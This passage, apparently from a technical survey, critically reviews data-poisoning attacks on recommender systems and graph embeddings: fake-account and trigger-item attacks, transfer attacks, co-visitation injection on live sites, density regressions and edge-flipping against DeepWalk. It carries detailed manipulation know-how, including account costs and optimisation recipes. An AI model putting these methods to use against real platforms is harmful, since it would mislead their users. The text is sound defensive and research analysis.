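Fang's team also describe the result at 0.5% as an increase of 150 times. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked recommenders that represent users and items as a graph, and reported that 1% fake users got a target recommended to 580 times more people in certain scenarios. That is possible only if fewer than 0.2% of users were recommended the item before the attack, so such multiples depend as much on how obscure the item was as on the strength of the attack.

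An attacker needs more fake accounts when a site tries to detect them. Fang's team trained a classifier on 800 fake and 800 real users, and removed every account it labelled as fake. With 1% fake users on Yelp, this left a hit rate of 18.3%, compared with 22.6% for half as many fake users and no classifier. The attacker therefore needed more than twice as many accounts for the same effect. A real site would probably detect fewer fake accounts at first, because this classifier had learned from 800 examples of the same attack.

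### A trigger item as a bridge

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that attackers typically need to control more than 1% of a platform's users, and reports lowering this to 0.05%. The Yelp results at 0.3% and 0.5% already contradict the 1% figure, at least for a model that trains only on known ratings. *IndirectAD* has a harder task because it attacks WRMF and two neural networks that also learn from clicks.

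The attack relies on a second product, called the trigger item. The target may be far from the tastes of the people the attacker wants to reach, so the attacker picks a trigger they are already inclined to like. Fake accounts click on both, which pulls the target towards the trigger, just as fake ratings pulled the obscure film towards *Alien* in the earlier example. IndirectAD adds a systematic search for the best trigger item.

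Suppose that everyone in the intended audience has the vector (1, 0), and that an item needs a score of 0.8 to enter their lists. A target with the vector (0, 1) scores 0, and a trigger with the vector (0.7, 0.2) scores 0.7. The trigger needs only 0.1 more to enter the lists, while the target needs 0.8 more. Accounts that click on both items move the target's vector in a direction that raises its score with the audience, but the target still has to reach 0.8 itself.

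To find a trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the data. The attacker then tries one round of optimisation for each candidate item, as if to promote that item, and records how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. After that, the attacker optimises the fake profiles for both items together, by minimising

α · (loss for the target) + (1 − α) · (loss for the trigger)

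with α = 0.5 in the main experiments.

On the Amazon Books data, a trigger found by this search led to a hit rate of 1.14%, compared with 0.53% for one chosen because it ranked higher with the intended audience than with other users. Testing all 20,679 books as candidates took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept over 95% of the hit rate.

### Twelve readers

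After filtering, the Books data has 21,965 users and 172,066 interactions. Mao's team calculate the share of fake users from the half of the data that the attacker sees, so 0.1% means ten accounts and 0.05% means five. If each account clicks on eight books, like the average real user, the two attacks need about 80 and 40 clicks. On a site with a million users, the same shares would be 1,000 and 500 accounts, while a 1% attack would need 10,000.

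Against WRMF, HR@20 was 1.14% with the ten accounts and 0.38% with the five. The unrolled attack by Tang's team, which Mao and colleagues used as their baseline, scored zero in both cases.

These percentages refer to one of ten groups of users with similar tastes in the data. In the paper's main comparison on Books, every hit rate is a whole multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests that the group had 1,050 members. Some of the later results for similar users don't fit that number, though. If it is correct, ten accounts got the book into 12 people's lists, and five accounts got it into 4 people's lists.

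Whether 1.14% counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Each list holds 20 of the 20,679 books, so a book placed at random would appear in about 0.1% of lists, and 1.14% is almost twelve times that. Before the attack, the book was in nobody's list. The attack used only ten accounts, which reached slightly more than one person each on average.

But the attack hardly changed the book's ranking for most of the group. When Mao and colleagues repeated the test with several values of α, the book reached the top 20 for about 1% of the group and stayed near the bottom for nearly everyone else, with an average position of about 19,650th out of 20,679.

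The attack was also weaker when the audience had mixed tastes. For a random third of the users, the hit rate was 0.40% with ten accounts and 0.01% with five, which is less than one person on average.

The baseline's result isn't zero throughout the paper either. In a later test on random users, the baseline achieved 0.31% with ten accounts, compared with 0.74% for IndirectAD. With five accounts, the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. IndirectAD's advantage therefore looks real with ten accounts but is uncertain with five. On MovieLens-1M, a share of 0.05% is a single fake user. The hit rate rose from 5.8% to 6.2% with that user, but two measurements without any attack differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

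A seller also needs some of the people who see the product to buy it. If one in a hundred does, an attack that reaches 12 people will most likely sell nothing. On a site a thousand times larger, the same proportions would give 10,000 fake accounts, 12,000 people reached and 120 sales, which might be worthwhile for an expensive product but not for a paperback. The attack could be more profitable if real users' clicks on the promoted product were included in the next round of training and promoted it further, but these experiments don't measure that effect.

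Putting the same two items in every fake profile also leaves a pattern. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that scores profiles by how often their pairs of items occur together elsewhere in the data. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.72 for IndirectAD and 0.60 for the baseline. Chance would give 0.5. Putting both items in only 30% of the fake profiles lowered the AUC to 0.61, but also cut the hit rate from 0.74% to 0.40%.

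An older detector had an AUC of at most 0.22, which Mao's team call "extremely low". A defender could still use it, because reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78.

### Attacking an unknown model

An attacker who uses fewer fake accounts may need to know more about the site's data or model. Fang's attack became weaker when the attacker saw fewer of the ratings, but knowing the length of the vectors made little difference. Mao's attacker sees half of the data and doesn't know what model the site uses. Xie and colleagues give their attacker all the real data but not the model, and try to reduce how much the attack weakens when the attacker optimises against one model and the site uses another.

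The SharpAP method adds one operation to each step of an existing attack. The attacker trains the surrogate as before, then shifts its vectors a short distance in the direction that weakens the attack most. The attacker calculates the gradients for the fake ratings there, so that the fake profiles still work on a model somewhat different from the surrogate. This takes one more pass over the data per step, or about 1% more computation if each retraining takes 100 passes.

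Xie's team justify the method with a proof, but the experiments are better evidence for it. The proof assumes that the victim's vectors lie close to the surrogate's, which, taken literally, is doubtful even for two copies of the same model. Rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions with vectors that are far apart.

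In the main test, the attacker added 60 fake users to MovieLens-1M and used WRMF as the surrogate. The table shows the share of users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20 recommendations, and how many more users that is than with no attack. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank items, LightGCN averages vectors over the graph of users and items, and SGL and SimGCL are variants of LightGCN.

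| Victim's model | No attack | Unrolled attack | With SharpAP | People added by the unrolled attack | People added with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 78 | 102 |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 23 | 84 |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 45 | 135 |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 15 | 35 |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 31 | 49 |

As expected, SharpAP helps most when the surrogate model differs from the recommender being attacked. Xie and colleagues report improvements of 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF, but those figures match the gains over no attack. Compared with the unrolled attack, SharpAP raises the hit rate by about 30% for BPR and 5% for WRMF.

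An obscure product remains hard to promote even with SharpAP. For targets in the most popular fifth of films, the combined attack raised WRMF's hit rate from 8.7% to 12.2%, equivalent to about 212 more people. For targets in the other four fifths, the hit rate rose from 0.26% to 0.53%, or about 16 more people.

An attacker may not need such methods against a model that ignores blanks. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2024) studied an attacker who knows only the average rating a group of similar users gives each item. The fake users give the target the top rating and imitate the group's ratings of other items. This was enough to promote an item to the group. Shams and Leith also found that the effect on the target's vector depends on how many of the group's members have rated the item, not on the group's size. A large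 group with few ratings of the target can therefore be attacked with few fake users.

### People reached per account

The experiments are easier to compare when expressed as numbers of accounts and people. The table uses WRMF for the last three rows and the version with SharpAP for both of Xie's data sets. The number of clicks for Books is based on an assumed eight clicks per account, and the number of readers is based on an assumed group of 1,050.

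| Experiment | Fake accounts | Fake ratings or clicks | People added | People per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (Fang and colleagues) | 58 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 45 |
| Amazon Books (Mao and colleagues) | 10 | 80 | 12 | 1.2 |
| MovieLens-1M (Xie and colleagues) | 60 | 2,300 | 102 | 1.7 |
| Amazon-book (Xie and colleagues) | 526 | 30,000 | 17 | 0.03 |

The attacks in the table aren't directly comparable, because Fang's team counts top ten lists, Mao's and Xie's teams count top 20 lists, Mao's attack targets one group, and Xie's promotes five items at once. But the table does show that the share of fake users predicts very little about an attack's reach. Both of Xie's attacks used 1%, and one reached more than fifty times as many people per account as the other. The move from 1% to 0.05% therefore shows that smaller attacks can have a measurable effect, but the number of fake accounts needed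 to reach each person hasn't fallen in the same proportion.

If each fake account costs one dollar to register and maintain (an invented price), the same figures put the cost of reaching one more person at about 2 cents in the Yelp experiment, 80 cents in Mao's and $31 in Xie's Amazon-book test.

### Tests on live websites

All of these attacks ran on copies of old data, but Yang, Gong and Cai (2017, *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*) tested theirs on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn themselves. They attacked features such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which probably relied on counting how often visitors viewed two items together rather than on matrix factorisation.

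YouTube had published its formula for the similarity of two videos:

similarity(i, j) = co-visits of i and j / (views of i · views of j)

Apart from a constant and the logarithm, this is PMI with views in place of row masses, so views and row masses have similar effects on how large an attack must be. Suppose a video with 2,000 views is listed beside another video because the two have 50 co-visits. A target with no co-visits needs 3 fake ones to overtake it if the target has 100 views, and 52 if it has 2,000. YouTube limited the advantage of targets with few views by excluding the least viewed videos.

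Yang, Gong and Cai chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site, and ran the attacks for three weeks from a single computer. On YouTube they injected about 2,400 co-visits every twelve hours, or about 100,000 in all. By the end, the average promoted video appeared beside more than 200 others, which had over 600,000 views in total. Those were past views, so the promoted video may have reached far fewer people.

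The attack had smaller effects on the other sites. On Yelp, an average target appeared beside more than 20 restaurants, and on LinkedIn the attack added about 15 appearances. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube, which the paper attributes to eBay hiding its view counts. Limited knowledge weakened the attack here too, but in simulations an attacker who saw only the public recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every co-visit count.

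The attack needed little money. Besides the computer, the only expense the paper gives a price for is a VPN service, at about $10 a month. The team used ten fake accounts on eBay, which gave registered users' visits more weight, and five real people's accounts on LinkedIn. They avoided features based on purchases because an attacker would have to buy the products.

These results are nine years old and describe five websites as they were then. Researchers have since worked on detecting such attacks. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, criticise earlier detectors for assuming that the defender knows the properties of an attack in advance.

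The method also seems to work poorly against learned vectors. Xie's team tested what appears to be the same attack, and 60 fake users raised WRMF's hit rate on MovieLens-1M from 6.14% to only 6.41%, a smaller increase than PGA produced. An attacker today may also face limits on registrations from one device, bot detection and searches for groups of linked accounts. Mao and colleagues say their experiments leave out all of these obstacles, and they warn against treating their hit rates as evidence about large commercial platforms.

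## How the size and density of the rating matrix change an attack's effect

With the same 1% share of fake accounts, Fang's team had far more success on Yelp than Xie's team had on MovieLens-1M. The two tests also used different attacks and recommenders, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rating matrix. In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the matrix's effect by comparing the same attacks across many small matrices.

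### Eighteen hundred small matrices

The team drew its matrices as random samples, 600 from each of three sources: the 20 million MovieLens ratings, 706,000 Yelp ratings, and 25 million records of what people played on the music site Last.fm, converted to ratings. Each sample had 100 to 2,500 users and 100 to 2,500 items. The team attacked every sample with six hand-designed recipes, using fake accounts equal to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the sample's users. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, describes the procedure.

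They did this for three recommenders, for a total of 97,200 attacks. One was matrix factorisation with 100 entries per vector. The other two were nearest-neighbour methods, which don't learn vectors. User-kNN predicts a rating from the ratings of the 40 most similar users, and item-kNN predicts it from the user's own ratings of the 40 most similar items.

The team then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several variables while the others stay the same. The outcome was the rise in HR@10 for the target items. Three of the variables describe the structure of the matrix:

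size = log₁₀ (users × items / 1,000)

shape = log₁₀ (users / items)

density = log₁₀ (ratings / (users × items))

Two more variables are Gini coefficients, which measure how unevenly the ratings are spread over items and over users. The item coefficient is 0 if every item has the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one item has nearly all of them. The last variable is the standard deviation of the ratings.

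The table gives the coefficients for all three sources combined, for an attack in which fake accounts, equal in number to 1% of users, promote a target and rate other items at random. An asterisk marks statistically significant coefficients.

| | User-kNN | Item-kNN | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.197* | −0.096* | +0.047* |
| Shape (users per item) | +0.153* | +0.108* | +0.204* |
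| Density | −0.729* | −0.550* | −0.253* |
| Concentration on few items | +0.728* | +0.439* | −0.032 |
| Concentration on few users | +0.552* | −0.008 | +0.101 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | −0.057 | +0.058 | −0.029 |
| Variation explained | 83% | 81% | 84% |

Density is measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so its coefficient gives the change associated with a tenfold increase. For matrix factorisation, a tenfold increase in density is associated with a rise in the hit rate that is 25 percentage points smaller, and a doubling with a rise about 8 points smaller. For user-kNN, a doubling is associated with a rise about 22 points smaller.

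The other five recipes also had less effect on denser matrices and more on matrices with many users per item. Merra suggests that the ratio of users to items matters because a target item has fewer others to overtake when there are fewer items. The effect of size is less consistent. Its coefficient is negative for user-kNN with all six recipes, but positive for matrix factorisation with all six, and significantly so for five. Deldjoo and colleagues summarise the effect of size as negative, which does not fit the matrix factorisation results.

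Across the six recipes, the six variables explain 74% to 83% of the variation in an attack's effect for user-kNN, 74% to 82% for item-kNN and 80% to 85% for matrix factorisation. The effect is therefore largely predictable from these variables in samples like these, but this doesn't show that changing a site's density would change its vulnerability.

### Why a fixed percentage favours dense matrices

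Part of the density result follows from measuring the attack as a percentage of users. If a site has m users, the attacker adds αm accounts, and every account rates the target. An average item has (ratings / items) honest ratings. The number of fake ratings for every honest one is therefore

αm / (ratings / items) = α / density

For a given attack percentage, the ratio of fake to honest ratings doesn't depend on the number of users. On the full MovieLens data, with a density of 0.54%, a 1% attack gives an average film almost two fake ratings for every honest one. At a density of 5%, the same percentage gives it one fake rating for every five honest ones. The attack should therefore have less effect on a denser matrix, where there are more honest ratings to offset the fake ones, just as a planted word pair has less effect when the words are common.

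If an attacker pays for each account, adding users to a site raises the cost of reaching a given ratio of fake to honest ratings, even when density stays the same. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, 500 items and 10,000 ratings, so its density is 2% and an average item has 20 ratings. A 1% attack adds ten accounts, which give an average target one fake rating for every two honest ones. If the site doubles its users and they rate as much as before, the density is still 2%, but an average item has 40 ratings and a 1% attack needs 20 accounts. The ratio is unchanged, so an experiment that fixes the attack at 1% of users would show no protection from the new users. But the attacker has to buy twice as many accounts to reach that ratio, and ten accounts would add only one fake rating for every four honest ones.

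If the original 1,000 users had instead each rated twice as many items, the ratio would have fallen to one in four for both measures. Extra ratings from existing users therefore dilute the attack by either measure, while extra users dilute it only if the number of fake accounts stays the same. In the regression, that number ranged from one to about 25 and rose with sample size.

The percentage also leaves out the other ratings each fake account has to supply. In their survey *Towards Robust Recommendation*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that attackers usually give a fake profile as many filler items as an average profile in the data. With profiles of that length, a 1% attack adds about 1% to the total number of ratings, so doubling the density doubles the number of ratings the attacker has to inject, even if the number of accounts stays the same.

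### Samples with seventeen ratings

Random sampling also makes it hard to separate the effect of density from that of size. A random selection of a site's users and items should have about the same density as the whole site, so most MovieLens samples should be close to 0.54%. According to the thesis, the team kept only samples with densities between 0.05% and 1%, but the MovieLens samples are listed with densities of 1% to 7%. One Yelp sample is listed with 240 cells, when 100 users and 100 items would give 10,000.

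The most likely explanation is that the team removed users and items that had no ratings left after sampling. A sample of 100 users and 100 items from Yelp should contain only about ten ratings, so removing the empty rows and columns would leave a tiny, dense matrix. The densest Yelp sample has a density of 7.1%, and if it is also the smallest, it holds about 17 ratings.

If this is right, much of the variation in density comes from small samples, and the densest matrices often have the least data. A regression can separate the effects of two such variables only by assuming that each effect is linear. That assumption must fail somewhere, because a hit rate can't go below zero or above 100%. For user-kNN on Last.fm, the density coefficient is −1.546, which implies that a tenfold increase in density would reduce the attack's effect by 155 percentage points.

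Small samples make the hit rate hard to interpret. The smallest Last.fm sample has 168 cells and, given the range of matrix shapes in the data, can't contain more than 14 artists, so a top ten list would include most of them. The average Last.fm sample has only about 200 artists, compared with about 450 films in the average MovieLens sample. This difference may be why the random attack raised matrix factorisation's hit rate more on Last.fm (69 points) than on MovieLens (48 points), although the average densities were similar (1.6% and 1.9%).

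Matrix factorisation on Yelp is an exception to the general pattern. Its density coefficient is positive for five of the six recipes, which would mean that denser matrices were easier to attack. For the random attack, however, the coefficients for density (+0.393) and size (+0.368) are nearly equal. Since the number of ratings equals size times density, they amount to a single effect of the number of ratings. The attack worked better on Yelp samples with more ratings, whether the matrix was larger or denser, perhaps because matrix factorisation learns too little from a few dozen ratings for fake profiles to exploit.

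The combined regression probably doesn't compare the three sites with one another. Its baseline for MovieLens is identical to the one in the regression for MovieLens alone, which suggests that the team measured each variable relative to its average for that site. The coefficients would then reflect only differences between samples from the same site.

A cleaner experiment would take one large matrix and delete honest ratings at random, while holding fixed the users, items, targets and number of fake accounts. It would also test optimised attacks, which can adapt to the matrix and might depend less on its density. Merra lists optimised attacks and deep-learning recommenders as future work.

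### Moving the vectors directly

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, changed the trained vectors rather than the data. They shifted the user and item vectors by a limited amount in the direction that most increases the training loss, then measured how much nDCG fell. nDCG is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the recommendation list.

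To vary the density, researchers made ten versions of each dataset by removing every user and item with fewer than k interactions, with k rising from 10 to 100. The strongest perturbation lowered nDCG by 44% on a version of MovieLens-1M with a density of 5.1%, and by 29% on a version with a density of 13.9%. The damage was also smaller when the matrix had fewer cells or fewer users per item.

This supports the idea that dense data produces sturdier vectors, but the experiment doesn't measure how many ratings a poisoner must add to move the vectors a given distance. In matrix factorisation, each honest rating of an item makes its vector harder to move. A dense matrix could therefore protect a site in two ways, since the attacker needs more fake ratings to move a vector and the movement then does less damage. Anelli's team tested only the second effect, and they measured overall accuracy rather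 than the promotion of one item. They also say that their perturbations don't represent an attacker who enters the system and changes its parameters.

Even the second effect has another possible explanation. The size of the shift was fixed, and the model had no penalty to keep its vectors short. If vectors grow longer when each user and item has more interactions, the same shift is smaller relative to their length.

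Anelli and colleagues varied density by removing rare items and inactive users, which also made the matrix smaller and left only the popular items. Their separate graphs for density, size and shape therefore show the same ten matrices in three different orders. They describe their results as consistent with the 2020 regression, but for size this is true only of matrix factorisation, since larger matrices were harder to attack when the recommender was user-kNN.

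### Active and inactive users

Density is an average over the whole matrix, and users of the same site can have very different numbers of ratings. In *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019) split users at the median into a more active half and a less active half, then tried to get a chosen item into a chosen user's top ten list. They used MovieLens-1M, which has a density of 4.5%, and a sample from Yelp that was 40 to 50 times sparser.

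In one attack, the attacker knows some of the victim's tastes, opens an account with those tastes, and copies the recommendations that account receives into the fake profiles. In the other, the attacker knows which users resemble the victim and copies the items those users rated most often into the fake profiles. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake accounts.

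| Data and attack | Slightly active, average of four recommenders | Highly active, average of four recommenders | Slightly active, matrix factorisation | Highly active, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, victim's tastes | 29% | 44% | 11% | 12% |
| Yelp, similar users | 67% | 73% | 40% | 43% |
| MovieLens, victim's tastes | 21% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| MovieLens, similar users | 42% | 26% | 16% | 18% |

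On average, highly active users were more resistant to attack than less active users on MovieLens, but less resistant on Yelp. The researchers conjecture that sparsity explains the difference. They suggest that an inactive Yelp user has rated too few items for an attacker to imitate convincingly, while an active MovieLens user's neighbours have such full profiles that a few fake ones make little difference.

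The two halves aren't comparable across the sites, though. The average user in the Yelp sample had fewer than five ratings, so even the highly active half can't have averaged more than ten. The average on MovieLens was 166. Both results would fit a single curve in which vulnerability rises with a user's first few ratings and falls once there are many, but two datasets aren't enough to test that.

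For matrix factorisation, users' activity changed success rates by at most three percentage points, but the difference was larger on MovieLens with 200 or 500 fake accounts. In those cases, the attack based on similar users succeeded with 81% of slightly active users and 60% of highly active ones.

The same experiment also tests the effect of density without relying on percentages, because the two sites had similar numbers of users (5,135 and 6,040) and faced the same numbers of fake accounts. Against matrix factorisation, the attack based on similar users succeeded more than twice as often on the sparse Yelp data as on MovieLens, but the attack based on the victim's tastes did no better on Yelp. Sparsity may therefore help an attacker, but how much seems to depend on the method.

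### A limit that tightens with every rating

For some recommenders, there is a proof that users with many ratings are better protected. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, consider a user who has rated n products on a site where a share r of the accounts is fake. Distortion is the root mean square difference between the predictions with and without the fake accounts, on a scale from 0 for the worst rating to 1 for the best. They prove that, for one class of algorithms,

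distortion ≤ √( (1/2n) · ln( 1/(1 − r) ) )

To guarantee a distortion of at most 0.05, or 0.2 stars on a scale from one to five, a user needs 3 ratings if 1% of accounts are fake, 22 if 10% are, and 139 if half are. The formula for this limit doesn't include the size or density of the matrix. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest data.

The proof applies to what Yan and Van Roy call linear algorithms. These estimate how probable each possible set of tastes is, and when two groups of accounts are combined, the new estimate is the weighted average of the estimates from each group. With a share r of fake accounts, it is

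(1 − r) · honest estimate + r · fake estimate

Whatever the attacker does, this mixture gives a user's actual ratings at least (1 − r) times the probability that the honest estimate alone would give them. The logarithm of the honest estimate's probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), however many ratings the user gives. This limit applies to the total distortion across the user's ratings, so the average distortion must shrink as n grows. Each rating that the fake data predicts badly lowers the fake data's weight in later predictions for that user.

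An attacker promoting one product can be effective within this limit. The formula restricts only the average distortion over n products, so all of the permitted distortion could fall on one. With 1% fake accounts, that product's predicted rating could shift by 0.07, or about 0.28 stars, however many ratings the user has given. This can greatly affect a top ten list, because many products have nearly equal predictions. Netflix offered a million dollars for reducing its prediction error by 0.024 on the same scale as the 0.07. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their result gives no guarantee for any particular product.

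The proof also does not cover the matrix factorisation that Koren and his colleagues describe. The linear class consists of kernel density methods, which compare a user with every stored profile and give similar profiles more weight. A weaker version of the limit, for large amounts of data, holds for naive Bayes, which sorts users into types. Yan and Van Roy say that this version also holds, under certain assumptions, for methods based on principal component analysis, which is related to matrix factorisation.

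Nearest-neighbour methods can violate the limit, and the paper's example depends on blank cells. In the example, all honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some products. For every honest profile, the attacker adds a copy that repeats its ratings and fills its blank cells with the opposite of the user's true preferences, so half of the accounts are fake.

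To predict whether a new user will like the next odd-numbered product, the algorithm uses the best-matching profiles among those that have rated it. These fall into three equally large groups: honest profiles, copies of them, and copies of profiles that had left the product blank. The first two groups correctly rate it 1 and the third rates it 0, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. The same error occurs at every odd-numbered product, because a copy that has matched the user so far can still be wrong about the next product. The distortion stays at about 0.24 however many ratings the user gives. If the honest users had rated everything, the copies would have had no blanks to fill and the attack would have had no effect.

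Yan and Van Roy also tested the three kinds of algorithm on ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users, with 10%, 30% or 50% fake accounts promoting half of the films. Distortion fell for all three as users gave more ratings. It was below the theoretical limit for kernel density estimation and naive Bayes, but far above it for the nearest-neighbour method. The effect on a nearest-neighbour method also depends on how it measures similarity. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) optimised fake users to become the nearest neighbours of as many real users as possible, and reported that methods using Euclidean distance were strongly resistant.

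In the 2020 regression study, nearest-neighbour methods were not consistently more vulnerable than matrix factorisation. On an average MovieLens sample, the random 1% attack raised the target's hit rate by 18 percentage points for user-kNN, 26 for item-kNN and 48 for matrix factorisation. On Yelp, it raised the hit rate by 61 points for both nearest-neighbour methods and 52 for matrix factorisation. Those attacks promoted a few items into lists of ten, where a small change in a prediction can decide whether an item appears, whereas Yan and Van Roy measured the average change over everything a user had rated.

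## Flipped edges against random-walk graph embeddings

A fake user adds a new row to a rating matrix and leaves everyone else's ratings unchanged. An attacker on a graph usually adds or removes links between existing nodes, and a single such flip can move the vectors of nodes several steps away. To choose flips well, the attacker has to predict how each one will change the trained vectors. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks, this prediction became practical once researchers had a formula for the matrix that DeepWalk factorises.

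### DeepWalk's matrix

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, derived the formula for DeepWalk trained with negative sampling, the word2vec method that Levy and Goldberg had analysed. It uses these symbols:

- A is the adjacency matrix.
- dᵢ is the degree of node i, and vol is the sum of all degrees, which is twice the number of links.
- P(i, j) = A(i, j) / dᵢ is the probability that a walk at i moves to j in one step, and Pʳ(i, j) is the probability that it is at j after r steps.
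- W is the window size, the largest number of steps between two nodes that still count as co-occurring.
- k is the number of random context nodes that training draws for each real pair.

A very long walk spends a share dᵢ/vol of its time at node i. The probability of finding it at i and then, r steps later, at j is therefore (dᵢ/vol) · Pʳ(i, j). If the two positions were independent, the probability would be (dᵢ/vol) · (dⱼ/vol). Dividing the first by the second gives vol · Pʳ(i, j) / dⱼ. Averaging over the steps in the window and dividing by k gives

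M(i, j) = vol / (k · W · dⱼ) · ( P(i, j) + P²(i, j) + … + Pᵂ(i, j) )

DeepWalk factorises log M, the shifted PMI matrix for nodes. Many entries of M are zero, so Qiu's team raise every entry below 1 to 1 before taking the logarithm. This has the same effect as flooring the word matrix at zero.

The result is exact only for infinitely long walks on a connected, undirected, non-bipartite graph. In a bipartite graph, the nodes split into two sets and every link runs between the sets. With W = 1, the formula describes LINE, an embedding method that uses only direct links.

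In an invented example, two clubs have ten members each. Each member knows the nine others in their own club and one partner in the other club, so every degree is 10 and vol is 200. A random walk from one member reaches any given other member of the same club in one step with probability 0.1 and in two steps with probability 0.08. With W = 2 and k = 1, the pair's entry in M is therefore 200/20 · 0.18 = 1.8.

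Now suppose that Ann, in the first club, gets to know a second person in the other club. The entry for Ann and her clubmate Bob falls to 1.65, although their link is unchanged. Random walks can now step from Ann to eleven people instead of ten, so they visit Bob less often.

### Walks and links without a slope

The gradients used in Li's recommender attack have no direct counterpart here, because the vectors are learned from randomly sampled walks on the graph and the sampling step isn't differentiable.

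Qiu's formula removes the sampling. If links can have weights between 0 and 1, the entries of M change smoothly with those weights, and the attacker can calculate a slope for each link.

But a real link is either present or absent, so an attacker has to round its weight to 0 or 1. Rounding an ideal rating of 3.7 stars to 4 loses little, whereas rounding an ideal link weight of 0.3 to 0 discards the change altogether. The slope also describes only the effect of small changes to the weight, while a flip changes it from 0 to 1 or back.

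### The recommender attack carried over to graphs

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, accept this loss. They let the link weights vary continuously, adjust them by following the gradients, and convert them to whole links only at the end. To add links, they pick the missing ones with weights closest to 1, and to delete links, they pick the existing ones with weights closest to 0.

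The effect of the link on the matrix is an extra factor in each slope that Li's attack doesn't have. Sun's team calculate the effect of the matrix on the vectors with Li's formula, but replace the user vectors with context vectors and leave out the penalty.

For LINE, the slope of the matrix with respect to a link's weight is 1/A(i, j), which is infinite for missing links because their A(i, j) is 0. Sun and colleagues therefore start missing links at a small weight such as 0.001, which gives a slope of 1,000, compared with 1 for an existing link. They run additions and deletions as separate attacks, so these slopes are never compared with each other.

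They also hold the degrees and vol constant when they calculate the slopes. In the clubs example, this leaves out the whole change in the entry for Ann and Bob, which comes only from Ann's higher degree and the larger vol.

Even so, the attack on link prediction was strong. Sun's team hid 15% of the links, added an equal number of unlinked pairs, and tested how well the embeddings could tell the two apart. The table gives the average precision (AP) on these pairs for two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. AP is 1 if every hidden link scores higher than every unlinked pair and about 0.5 for random guesses.

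| Attack | Cora, no change | Cora, 25 links | Cora, 300 links | Citeseer, no change | Citeseer, 25 links | Citeseer, 300 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to DeepWalk's graph | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.503 | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.433 |
| Add to LINE's graph | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.766 | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.570 |
| Delete from DeepWalk's graph | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.835 | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.832 |
| Delete from LINE's graph | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.861 | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.880 |
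| Add at random, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.942 |

When the attack added 300 links, DeepWalk did no better than guessing on Cora and worse than guessing on Citeseer. Adding links at random had no effect. Citeseer has 3,668 links, so the 300 are about 8% of the total and the 25 are 0.7%.

The attacker knew which node pairs the test would contain and optimised against them, but was not allowed to flip those pairs. An attacker who wanted to damage link prediction in general, without knowing which pairs would be tested, would probably do less harm per flip.

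The optimisation added little for some goals. To make two nodes look more similar, the attack mostly linked each to the other's neighbours. A simple method based on personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often random walks from a starting node reach them, did about as well. Random links worked almost as well as optimised ones at making two nodes look less similar in DeepWalk on Cora.

Sun and colleagues also ran the attack on a coauthor network of 1,000 researchers, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security. Only 3.6% of the links crossed between the fields. Deleting five links lowered the similarity of John C. Mitchell (security) and Trevor Hastie (machine learning) from 0.67 to 0.37, and the two most important of the five lay on the shortest path between the two researchers. When the attacker added links to disrupt predictions overall, 39 of the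 top 40 crossed between the fields.

### What the embedding throws away

Bojchevski and Günnemann start from a different objective, which needs no list of pairs. In their experiments DeepWalk's vectors have 64 entries, so the best possible embedding keeps the 64 largest singular values of the log matrix, which belong to its strongest patterns, and discards the rest. The loss of that embedding is

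√( sum of the squares of the discarded singular values )

In a general attack, the attacker tries to make this loss as large as possible, so that short vectors can no longer summarise the graph well. The loss of the best embedding can be computed directly from the matrix, which reduces the two nested problems to one and means the attacker doesn't have to sample walks or train vectors.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann first tried a gradient-based estimate of the loss, which also requires holding a dense matrix of all node pairs in memory. On 20,000 random flips of Cora, with 32-dimensional embeddings, its correlation with the true loss was only 0.11. Their second estimate, which treats a flip as a discrete change rather than an infinitesimal one, had a correlation of 0.90.

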